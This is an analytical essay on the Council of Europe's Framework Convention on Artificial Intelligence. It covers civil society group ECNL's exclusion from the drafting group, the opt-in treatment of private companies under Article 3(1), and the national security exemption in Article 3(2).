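# Marlena Wisniak, ECNL and the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence

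## The negotiations and ECNL's limited access to them

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which binds all its members and is enforced by the European Court of Human Rights. It has also written treaties on cybercrime and data protection that countries outside Europe have joined.

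In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), the first binding international treaty on AI. States and the European Union can become Parties by ratifying it, and must then ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study of the negotiations, Wade Hoxtell points out that the Convention creates no new rights. It applies existing ones to AI through broad principles such as transparency and accountability, and each Party has considerable freedom in how it carries them out.

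A preparatory committee studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. The Committee on AI took over in January 2022, held its first plenary meeting that April and finished its draft in March 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among those that signed that month.

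According to the Council of Europe, its 46 members negotiated the convention with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and six other states, including Argentina and Australia. The United States had no vote, but Hoxtell found that it and the European Commission, the EU's executive, dominated the talks.

### ECNL's seat

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) works on the law that affects civil society. It joined the talks on behalf of the Conference of INGOs, the body through which international non-governmental organisations take part in the Council of Europe. On 4 April 2022, the day of the first plenary, ECNL announced in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) that it had been confirmed as the Conference's representative. It also reminded readers that civil society groups thought the preparatory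 committee's recommendations too weak. A year later, in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), ECNL called itself the Conference's "expert representative".

The Conference had a slightly different standing from other non-governmental groups. The Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* page lists it as a "participant" in the Committee on AI, whereas organisations such as AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, were non-voting observers. The difference mattered little because neither status gave access to the meetings where states wrote the text.

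Marlena Wisniak is Senior Legal Manager at ECNL and leads its policy and advocacy on AI and emerging technologies, according to undated author biographies from Just Security and ICCT, both titled *Marlena Wisniak*. She previously oversaw content governance on Twitter's legal team and ran the civil society and academic portfolios at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Neither biography gives dates for her ECNL post, and no statement by her on the Convention is known. Her colleague Francesca Fanucci spoke for ECNL on the treaty, and SecurityWeek quoted Fanucci as an ECNL legal expert on the weaknesses of the finished text.

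### How access worked

Hoxtell explains that only recognised members, participants and observers could take part, and that a new observer needed a review and the consensus of the member states. In January 2023 four organisations, including the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), made their case at a session restricted to heads of member-state delegations. The committee admitted all four, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023), but Hoxtell thinks the procedure probably kept other groups away.

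Observers could speak in plenary, comment on drafts in writing and propose wording, but they could not vote. They also could not take part in the drafting group, where only potential signatories worked on the text between plenaries, as AlgorithmWatch explained in *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*.

The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records how Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the committee, said drafting meetings and plenaries should fit together. Every drafting meeting would fall between two plenaries. At the first plenary, anyone present could comment and suggest text. Within a few days of the drafting meeting, everyone would receive the new wording with reasons for the changes. They could then respond in writing, and again at the second plenary.

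That scheme needed frequent plenaries, but after one around the start of June 2023, the committee did not plan another until the second half of October, according to a Council of Europe list of decisions. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) reported that delegates expected to hold four or five informal drafting meetings on the disputed points, and only that one plenary, before adoption. The committee went beyond this, meeting again in December and scheduling two more plenaries for January and March 2024, but the Council of Europe also announced "a number of informal Drafting Group meetings" between those two. Observers could still send written comments, which the drafting group was instructed to consider, but they had lost the regular alternation that Schneider had offered them in place of a seat.

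Secrecy made commenting harder. Hoxtell reports that the drafting group's documents were classified, so non-state representatives could not freely share them with their members for advice. This must have particularly hampered the Conference of INGOs, whose purpose is to speak for other organisations. The committee did, however, release a revised draft in February 2023 and a consolidated one that July.

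Hoxtell found that non-state participants had little time to study drafts, and that civil society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure somebody had noted them. For *Beyond Code*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed six representatives of civil society organisations about this treaty and the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The interviewees similarly described a cycle in which states drafted in private, announced their progress in plenary and set strict deadlines, so that small organisations could only react and had scarcely any time to agree a position internally. They often said that civil society had gone from active participant to sidelined observer.

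### The closing of the drafting group

The interviewees were comparing the negotiations with the preparatory committee. Only the Council's member states were members of that committee, but 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations took part in its work, according to the Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2022). Non-state representatives could also join its working groups.

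Exactly when ECNL was excluded from the drafting is disputed. According to the official account, the Committee on AI decided at its second plenary, in September 2022, to set up a drafting group that would be restricted to potential Parties and report back to the plenary.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation that attended as an observer, gives a different account. In *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ICC reported that the United States had proposed the closed group in September and that Canada and the United Kingdom had spoken in favour, but that the committee had never formally approved the idea by consensus. The minutes nevertheless presented it as approved. ICC's earlier note, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), does not mention such a decision, but it is a short summary, mostly about the content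 of the draft, so the omission is only weak evidence that no decision was made.

Euractiv published a similar version in January 2023. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes its central claims that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public, and that the Council's secretariat wrote the proposal into the minutes under American pressure because it wanted the United States to sign the treaty. The claim about pressure comes from anonymous sources, and later accounts add little support. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* summarizes the Euractiv article, and members of the US Congress also relied on it when they complained to Secretary of State Antony Blinken that October in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2023). ICC is a more useful source on the missing decision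 because it was present, although as an observer it also stood to lose its place in the drafting.

The committee reopened the matter at its third plenary, on 11–13 January 2023. Six organisations had written to Schneider to object: the Conference of INGOs, AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to watch. At the meeting they pressed for permission to watch, and the Conference's representative reminded the states of its special status with the Council of Europe.

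Four member states supported closer observation of the drafting. ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the delegations sympathetic to the request. A reversal briefly seemed possible, but the United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the decision, and the other countries agreed. The committee noted the concerns and left the group unchanged. At the same meeting, it adopted an amended version of the September minutes without stating publicly what it had changed.

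The voting members had a clear choice in January, whatever happened in September, and they kept observers out. The United States may well have started the exclusion, and the secretariat may have helped, but European governments had enough votes to reverse it and did not.

### Objections and reasons

On 28 January 2023, two weeks after losing that argument, seven organisations including the Conference of INGOs addressed a joint statement to the committee, which Access Now published as *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). ECNL did not sign under its own name. The signatories described themselves as observers outside the drafting group and did not ask again for seats. Most of the statement lists what the treaty should contain, including mandatory impact assessments for public bodies and independent oversight that includes civil society.

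The signatories' procedural argument was brief. They wanted the Convention to advance the Council of Europe's mandate to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also cited a judgment that week by the EU's Court of Justice on the transparency of political institutions' committee meetings. They conceded that the ruling did not bind the Council of Europe, but argued that it showed how much the legitimacy and accountability of democratic institutions depend on openness.

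Other critics went further and accused the committee of breaking its own rules. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes did so four days earlier in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), on the legal site Verfassungsblog. A joint letter of July 2023, which Digitale Gesellschaft published as *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), repeated the charge. The rule in question is a line in the committee's terms of reference about "strengthening the role and meaningful participation of civil society in its work". Hoxtell also thinks the exclusion went against this line. But the wording is softer than the charge, since the committee must only "contribute" to this aim "where relevant", which doesn't guarantee anyone a place at every meeting.

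The appeal to past practice seems stronger. Hickok and her co-authors noted that the Council had recently modernised its data protection treaty in an open process that included civil society. They acknowledged the 2001 cybercrime treaty as a counterexample, which they attributed to the priority given to police cooperation after the attacks of 11 September. A human rights treaty on AI looks more like the data protection case.

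Schneider answered that involving outside groups in treaty-making had never meant opening every step to them. He said civil society had already had extensive influence through the preparatory committee, and its insights had gone into the first draft. Government officials told Hoxtell that a group of states alone would work faster and that its members would speak more candidly, since information about national positions had been leaking and complicating the talks.

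The first draft did leak, and Statewatch published it with comments from several governments. Closing the group did not end the leaks. In June 2023 Euractiv printed the wording of an American proposal on how far the treaty should apply to private companies, although that text had gone to a plenary that observers attended. Euractiv reported that the talks were secret because governments did not want the public to know their positions, especially the United States, which was trying to narrow the treaty. Diplomats and campaigners were describing the same secrecy, which let delegations speak freely but also kept outsiders from holding them to account for what they asked for.

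Speed is the weaker reason, because the delay that Hoxtell documents came from the European Commission. The Commission was still steering the AI Act through the EU's institutions and did not want the Convention to get ahead of the Act. In August 2022 it wrote to EU governments telling them not to engage further in the talks, according to a Euractiv report that Statewatch quotes. The Conference of INGOs and seven other civil society groups protested in a reply published by CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and urged the EU not to delay the work.

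In November 2022, EU governments gave the Commission a formal mandate to negotiate, and it changed course. By January it was participating actively, and the EU was defending the closed drafting group. In *EU participates actively in Council of Europe negotiations*, the EU's diplomatic service counted the agreement on working methods as part of that month's "significant progress". Even so, Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to spring 2023. The committee had planned to finish that November but took until March 2024.

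### Sixty-eight representatives

The Council of Europe presents the process as inclusive, saying that 68 representatives from civil society, academia and industry were "actively involved" in developing the Convention. Hoxtell gives the same number but writes that, although these representatives could take part in plenary sessions, governments kept them out of the group that wrote the treaty.

Both descriptions can be true, because the figure measures admission, not influence. It also counts human rights groups and technology companies together, although they wanted different things from the talks. The limits on access applied to Meta and Microsoft as much as to ECNL. But Hoxtell found that company representatives chose to hold back because they realised early on that the treaty would rest on high-level principles and create no new direct obligations for them. Their attendance dropped considerably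 after the July 2023 draft. Civil society groups wanted to change the text, so they had much more to lose from the limits.

A government source told Hoxtell that the organisations' arguments had affected negotiating positions and influenced the Convention and, to a greater extent, the Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with it. Hoxtell credits them with helping to secure the requirement in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with the commentary's language on environmental impact. Two of the organisations that Ki and colleagues interviewed thought they had influenced the treaty's human rights language. Another thought it had only promoted particular arguments and swayed a few countries.

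Hoxtell's study draws on official documents, press reports and seven anonymous interviews, only one of them with a civil society representative. Several of the findings that matter most here each rest on a single interview, including the restriction on sharing drafts, the need to repeat comments in plenary and the official's testimony that civil society had an effect. Ki and colleagues add interviews with civil society, but only six of the 17 organisations they approached agreed to talk, and since both sets of interviews are anonymous, the same person could appear in each. The central fact doesn't depend on interviews, because the Council of Europe's own records show that observers asked to sit in on the drafting and that the states refused. "Actively involved" is therefore a misleading description of the drafting, though a fair one of the plenaries.

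### After the negotiations

The Convention provides for a Conference of the Parties, a body of official representatives that will review how Parties carry out their obligations once the treaty is in force. The Council of Europe says the Conference must also "facilitate co-operation with relevant stakeholders", which leaves open whether an organisation like ECNL may attend, speak or see documents. The treaty contains no rules of procedure for the Conference, so the first Parties will write them. In GPPi's later policy brief *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), Hoxtell urges the EU to use its position among the first Parties to obtain "structured channels for civil-society participation" and the publication of states' compliance reports.

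The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, which follows the Committee on AI, has a mandate from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027 under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025). Civil society organisations that were observers in the old committee could apply to the new one through a written procedure, while newcomers must have a hearing before the plenary, which then decides. According to the Council of Europe (2026), 24 former observers have been admitted. Before the new committee began work, Hoxtell expected a body of this kind to send recommendations to the Conference of the Parties and, if the Convention needed changing, to relaunch negotiations. If that happened, the states would have to decide again who may attend the drafting.

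## Whether the treaty should bind private companies

On 5 March 2024, with one plenary left, 101 organisations sent the negotiating states the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). ECNL signed it in its own name, as did the Conference of INGOs and 29 individuals. Besides digital rights groups, the signatories included the European Broadcasting Union and federations of journalists, public service workers and military personnel. In January, AlgorithmWatch had announced a similar appeal with more than 30 organisations. *Europe's Approach to AI regulation*, by Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann, described that appeal while the committee was meeting in Strasbourg.

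The March signatories wanted the treaty "to cover equally the public and private sectors". They argued that companies provide most AI systems and often run them too, so a treaty that let states leave companies out would give those companies a "blank check" and offer people little protection.

Companies build most AI systems, but a state can regulate them through its own laws, so a treaty may not need to. The signatories' case is strongest for people in countries without such laws, where a treaty that covers only public bodies would add no protection when a bank or an employer uses AI.

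The earliest drafts would have met the demand that the treaty bind private companies. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions and found that those of June 2022 and early 2023 applied to both public and private actors. They also regulated companies directly, through the categories of AI "provider" and "user". The July 2023 draft omitted these provisions, along with several specific rights for individuals, such as a right to human review.

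The signatories were responding to a later draft, which the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December. It contained three competing versions of the article on scope:

- Option A applied the Convention to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, states would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
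- Option C had the same general scope as A, but states would only have to address private-sector risks "progressively".

Even B and C gave states some duty concerning companies, so "blank check" was too strong for the published wording. It was closer to what the United States was seeking in the talks.

### The case for leaving companies out

The United States held that it could accept binding rules on public uses of AI but not on private ones. Hoxtell traces this position to domestic law. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, mostly by executive order. Its order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The administration could agree to rules for companies working on behalf of those agencies because it already had authority over them.

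Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the United States. The law firm Akin's summary, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), adds Israel and reports that the group's members threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

American technology associations opposed binding rules more broadly. The Software and Information Industry Association, the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance warned Secretary of State Antony Blinken against "relinquishing the US's regulatory authority to an unelected European body" in a letter dated 24 January 2024 and published by SIIA (2024). They said that Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI and that state legislatures were considering more than 170 bills. They also argued that binding rules might conflict with the voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to the White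 House, such as outside testing before release.

Their third worry was discrimination. Five of the six companies that the EU had singled out under its Digital Markets Act were American, and none was European.

The argument about timing has some merit, since a treaty could have committed the United States to an approach before Congress had chosen one. The argument about lost authority is weaker. The United States would not be bound unless it ratified the Convention, and Article 26 has each Party set up or designate its own oversight bodies, so no European regulator would supervise American companies under it. The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that regulates companies directly, so it is also a poor comparison for a Council of Europe treaty.

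Some American politicians disagreed with industry. The members of Congress who complained to Blinken in October 2023 about the closed drafting group also urged him to support a treaty covering both the public and private sectors. They reminded him that the administration had called the companies' voluntary commitments only a first step towards binding obligations.

Many European governments had a different reason to compromise. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU states cared more about attracting many signatories than about an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the Convention contained. People in countries without a comparable law had more to lose from one.

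### Opting in and opting out

By January 2024 the dispute had narrowed to whether the treaty would cover private companies by default. Under the opt-in model, which the United States wanted, the treaty's obligations would apply to companies only if a state chose to extend them. Under the opt-out model, they would apply unless a state exempted itself.

The European Commission first wanted the treaty to cover both the public and private sectors in full. It then offered an opt-out as a concession. According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the opt-out would have applied only to certain obligations and for a limited time. The Commission argued that AI can threaten human rights whether a public body or a company uses it. An opt-out was also consistent with the AI Act, which places duties on both.

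The January plenary ended without agreement, and the United States was still trying to exclude companies when the final talks opened in March, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

A permanent, unlimited opt-out would have let the United States reach the same legal result as an opt-in. The difference would have been political, since the country would have had to exempt its companies openly from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell thinks the final compromise appealed to the United States partly because it avoided such an open exemption. The Commission's time limit would have added a legal difference, because companies would eventually have come under the treaty's obligations.

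Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won, though the Commission secured one condition, that each state must declare how it will deal with private companies. He also says the EU's resistance ensured that the treaty covers companies working for public bodies. This seems to give the EU too much credit, since by his own account the United States had accepted this coverage from the start.

### What Article 3(1) requires

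Article 3(1) of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) has two parts. Subparagraph (a) requires each Party to apply the convention to AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf".

The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines "public authorities" broadly, as any public-law body at any level, from supranational to municipal, together with private persons exercising official authority. "Acting on their behalf" includes companies that work under a contract with a public authority or otherwise provide public services. A firm that runs a welfare ministry's fraud-detection system would therefore fall under (a). Stoyanova compares this with the general rules of international law on when a state is responsible for private conduct, but warns that the boundaries of "public powers" are open to argument. It could be hard to decide, for example, whether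 a privatised service is covered.

Subparagraph (b), the private-sector clause, obliges each Party to "address risks and impacts" from private actors' AI activities, to the extent that (a) does not cover them. "Address" is vague, but a Party must do so "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of the Convention", which is to make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Drawing on this phrase, the Explanatory Report says that merely acknowledging a risk is not enough. A Party has to adopt measures or maintain existing ones.

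It can then comply either by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters (Articles 4 to 22) contain nearly all the substance of the Convention, including its provisions on discrimination, privacy, transparency, remedies and risk assessment. According to the Explanatory Report, other appropriate measures need not include new legislation and may be "administrative and voluntary".

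Each Party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can amend the declaration at any time. The drafters expected Parties that do not apply Chapters II to VI to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but set no deadline. The clause also doesn't stop a Party that applies those chapters from switching to looser measures. It forbids a Party to use its choice to weaken its other international human rights obligations.

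### An exemption or a duty

Critics describe this arrangement as an exemption. Hoxtell also uses that word, and at one point writes that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications. Elsewhere he writes, more precisely, that the Commission prevented full exclusion and that states have to explain how they will address private-sector risks.

Stoyanova reads (b) as a binding obligation on states to regulate companies. She compares it with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds states but can require them to protect people from harm by private actors. The European Commission, which had failed to strengthen the clause, took a similar view. Its proposal for ratification, *COM(2025) 265* (2025), described Parties as "obliged" to address risks from the private sector.

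The treaty's text supports Stoyanova on the legal point. A Party that did nothing about private AI would breach Article 3(1)(b), even if it chose "other appropriate measures". Article 24 also requires each Party to report on its activities under Article 3(1)(a) and (b) within two years of becoming a Party.

Negotiators made the final wording firmer than the December options by removing "progressively", so a Party cannot claim that the duty only starts later. But they also made it looser in another way. Options B and C both tied a state's action on companies to the Convention's own requirements or their "realisation", whereas a Party that chooses other appropriate measures now only has to conform with the treaty's general object and purpose.

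Stoyanova goes further and finds it hard to distinguish the two ways of complying at all. She has a point, because Chapters II to VI are themselves flexible. Most of their articles require a Party to "adopt or maintain measures", and the Explanatory Report allows guidance and other non-binding measures there too. Still, a Party that applies these chapters to companies must address remedies, documentation, complaints and risk assessment in some way, whereas a Party that takes other measures can decide for itself which risks matter and how much to do about them.

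The critics are therefore right that Chapters II to VI do not cover companies unless a Party chooses otherwise, but they are wrong about the treaty as a whole, because no Party may ignore companies. The weakness is enforcement, since it would be hard to prove that a voluntary code was not an "appropriate" measure, and the Conference of the Parties can only make recommendations about how a Party interprets the clause. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) made a similar complaint, regretting that the treaty covers public and private actors unequally.

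### The three declarations

The declarations show how much information the Commission's condition has produced. Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three:

| Signatory | Date | Choice for private actors |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
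| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |

Norway made its choice in a single sentence when it signed. Ukraine's declaration is longer but repeats the language of Article 3(1)(b) without naming a law, an authority or a planned measure. If other states follow Ukraine, readers will learn from the declarations which option each Party has chosen but almost nothing about what it will do.

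In the declaration it submitted when it ratified, the EU says it will apply the chapters to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU law may contribute. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved ratification, names some of that law, including the directive on equal treatment in employment and the General Data Protection Regulation.

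The Council of Europe (2026) listed 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, so 18 had not declared a choice. The latest to sign were North Macedonia in May and Albania in June. The Dutch Treaty Database's change log, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, contains no further declaration on private actors up to 29 June. The 18 have not broken any rule, since they can wait until they ratify. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, the four states that Hoxtell names as supporters of the opt-in model. What these four choose would be the strongest evidence for or against ECNL's fears.

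### A hiring system under each declaration

The Explanatory Report names recruitment as one of the uses of AI that could violate human rights. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to rank job applicants and rejects a woman because of her low score, and she suspects discrimination. If a ministry had used the same system to fill its own posts, subparagraph (a) would apply regardless of any declaration. Because the employer is private, the outcome depends on the declaration made by the country where she applied, assuming the Convention is in force there.

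Norway's government would need measures for each relevant part of Chapters II to VI. Article 10 covers discrimination, and Article 16 covers risk assessment, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Article 14 covers remedies, including enough information for the affected person to contest the decision and an effective way to complain to an authority. These duties have qualifications, and Norway could meet many of them with existing discrimination and data protection law, but it could not leave out complaints or risk assessment altogether.

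Ukraine would have to address the risk that hiring systems discriminate, but it could do so through guidance for employers or a voluntary industry code. The Convention would not require Ukraine to ensure that the supermarket gave her an explanation or that she had somewhere to complain. She could still rely on Ukraine's law and its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, as she could before the AI treaty.

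In an EU country, she would depend mainly on the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it classes recruitment systems as high-risk and sets requirements for the companies that develop them. But Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann complained that private companies are exempt from two important duties on deployers of high-risk systems: assessing the impact on fundamental rights beforehand and registering the deployment in a public database. They also objected that a developer could escape the high-risk requirements by declaring that its system performs only preparatory or narrow procedural tasks. A developer could claim this more easily for a tool that sorts application forms than for one that ranks the applicants.

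These gaps do not necessarily put the EU in breach. Article 16 requires a Party to have measures for assessing risks, but it does not require every employer to carry out an assessment, so duties on developers might be enough. The applicant could also use EU employment equality and data protection law. Her position is formally better than in Ukraine, but the EU is "applying Chapters II to VI" only as far as it thinks its existing laws already do.

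Those laws are also changing. The Council approved ratification on 21 April 2026. Two days later, *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that member states were flexible about changing the Act's risk classification and that grace periods were among the less contentious issues. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reported that ten countries, including Germany and France, had asked for more realistic deadlines, although their concern was industrial AI and its overlap with machinery law. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) announced that the Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August, but those rules do not determine an employer's obligations to job applicants.

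The EU's declaration is not tied to a particular version of the AI Act, so the EU can change the protection people receive under it by amending the Act, without submitting a new declaration. If the EU lengthened the grace period for hiring systems or narrowed the high-risk category, the applicant would depend more on older equality and data protection law. The EU's promise to the other Parties to apply all of Chapters II to VI would stay the same.

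## Whether national security should be exempt

American officials argued that the treaty should cover national security, while the European Commission held out for an exemption and got one. This reversed their positions on private companies, where the EU had wanted the treaty to cover more and the United States less. ECNL and other civil society groups were closer to the Americans on national security.

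### The position paper of September 2023

The Conference of INGOs, which ECNL represented in the talks, opposed a "blanket exemption" for national security in a short paper, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. Such an exemption would take the whole field out of the treaty without an assessment of whether that was necessary and proportionate in each case. According to ECNL, seven other observers endorsed the paper, including AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and Fair Trials.

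The argument begins with the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers national security. Under the Convention, states may restrict certain rights, such as privacy, free expression and freedom of assembly, on national security grounds, but any restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The Conference found the same approach in United Nations treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

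States have some discretion, known as the "margin of appreciation", when they weigh a right against a reason for restricting it. The Conference cited *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) to show that this discretion never amounts to a blanket exception. *Handyside* was about a schoolbook that the British authorities had seized as obscene, so it supports the general principle but is little evidence of how strictly the Strasbourg court treats security services. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, find that the court has been inconsistent in how much discretion it allows states on security. They also point to Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states suspend some of their obligations in wartime. States would not need that article if the treaty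 did not apply to defence.

The Conference also argued that the European Convention on Human Rights would not make an exemption harmless, because that convention binds only the countries that have joined it. The paper named Mexico, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel as likely Parties to the AI treaty, and others could join later. The core European standards would bind none of these countries unless the AI treaty itself contained them.

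The argument depends mostly on this last step. An exemption from an AI treaty does not restrict anyone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, so people in the 46 member states would keep that protection. There is a gap in protection outside Europe, but it is smaller than the paper implies. All five countries the paper names have ratified the UN covenant it cites. Mexico also accepts the binding jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The other four have no court like that one or the one in Strasbourg.

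The Conference offered the negotiators two alternatives:

- The treaty could leave national security unmentioned, so that each Party's courts would weigh it against human rights in line with existing treaties.
- The treaty could mention national security only as a legitimate ground for restricting the rights it sets out, provided that restrictions were "clearly established by law" and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

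The second proposal seems better because it would have given every Party the same test. Silence would have left judges without guidance, and in many countries they cannot apply a treaty directly.

The latest public draft, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), was already fairly close to what the Conference wanted. Its article on scope had no security exemption. Its chapter on principles allowed exceptions for national security, but only those that a Party's domestic law and international obligations permitted. The chapter on risk management had no such clause, so intelligence services would have had to assess the risks of their AI systems like any other public body. But these were the chair's proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed.

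### Banned systems under a security label

A few weeks before the position paper, ECNL announced a blog post, *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, by its legal adviser Francesca Fanucci and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for new law on autonomous weapons. They worried about the combined effect of the exemptions in the AI Act and the convention. They argued that even if the AI Act banned a system as an unacceptable risk, a government could have it "resuscitated" or "recycled" for national security.

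The AI Act as adopted supports their argument. It prohibits AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The Convention could have added little protection, since it bans nothing itself and Article 16 only requires Parties to assess whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.

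Fanucci and Connolly also argued that the label is unreliable, because the same technology often has military and civilian uses. A university could use an army's tool for sorting job applications, for example. Their main example of abuse was Pegasus, spyware that the NSO Group nominally developed for security purposes but that governments used against journalists, lawyers and dissidents. Pegasus shows how easily a security label can hide political surveillance. But some of the governments that misused it were European and already bound by human rights law, so another general commitment would probably not have stopped them.

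More practically, they demanded risk and impact assessments before a system is deployed and throughout its use. An assessment might catch a problem before it harms anyone, whereas a court usually becomes involved afterwards. They accepted that individual states could still regulate security uses without a treaty, but thought separate national rules would be ineffective because defence policies are so interconnected.

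Japan had raised a related difficulty a year earlier, in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022). The first draft of the treaty exempted only "national defence", and Japan asked how this differed from the broader "national security". It also questioned whether anyone could sharply separate a system's intended uses while it was still being designed.

### Why the EU wanted an exemption

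National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not mention national security. According to Hoxtell, member states insisted on excluding it too. The final Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them.

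That settled the Commission's position on the Convention. Hoxtell reports, from an interview with a Commission representative, that EU governments gave it no mandate to include national security. The Commission then insisted that the treaty follow the AI Act. A recital in the EU's ratification papers, reproduced by EU Monitor, gives the same reasons, citing the Act's exemption and Article 4(2).

The argument from Article 4(2) explains why the Commission could not agree to cover security, but not why the treaty should have left it out. If member states are responsible for national security, they can also accept treaty obligations about it, as they did when they ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. Each of the 27 would probably have had to ratify the AI treaty alongside the EU, which was a practical obstacle. But that is a reason of convenience, and the governments that withheld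 the mandate could have accepted the obligations themselves.

The AI Act's national security exemption is also an insecure model for the Convention's. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act's exemption goes against earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. It adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. Even if the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the Act's exemption, the Convention's would remain.

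Another argument for the exemption is that it makes little difference, because existing human rights law already covers security services. But that is also a reason to include them, since the convention would have added procedures for intelligence services to follow, such as risk assessment and record-keeping, without giving them new rights to respect. Those procedures could be burdensome for secret work, but the Conference's second wording would have let states depart from them where they could justify it.

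### Why the United States argued for inclusion

Hoxtell gives two American reasons for having the treaty cover national security. Any government might eventually seek to join, and countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, would then have to accept limits on their security uses of AI to become Parties. American officials also thought that if the treaty was to set a global standard, states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

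The point about China is the weaker reason. Hoxtell attributes it to a single interview, with a civil society representative. Babická and Giacomin explain that a state that did not take part in the negotiations can join only by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the Parties. The Parties could therefore keep China out whatever the treaty covered. The second reason has better support because a government participant in the talks also gave it. It is close to the Conference's own argument about global standards.

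The United States gave way when it became clear that the EU and other states could not change their position. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) relates the "broad carve out" for security to a familiar trade-off, in which stricter human rights treaties attract fewer ratifications. Hoxtell similarly thinks the exemption made the treaty acceptable to more states. That may be true of European governments, but the exemption was not needed to get the United States to sign, whereas the flexibility on private companies was.

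### What Article 3(2) says

Under the final text published by the Council of Europe, a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A Party may still choose to apply the convention to these activities. Babická and Giacomin urge states to use the exemption only where they can guarantee respect for human rights.

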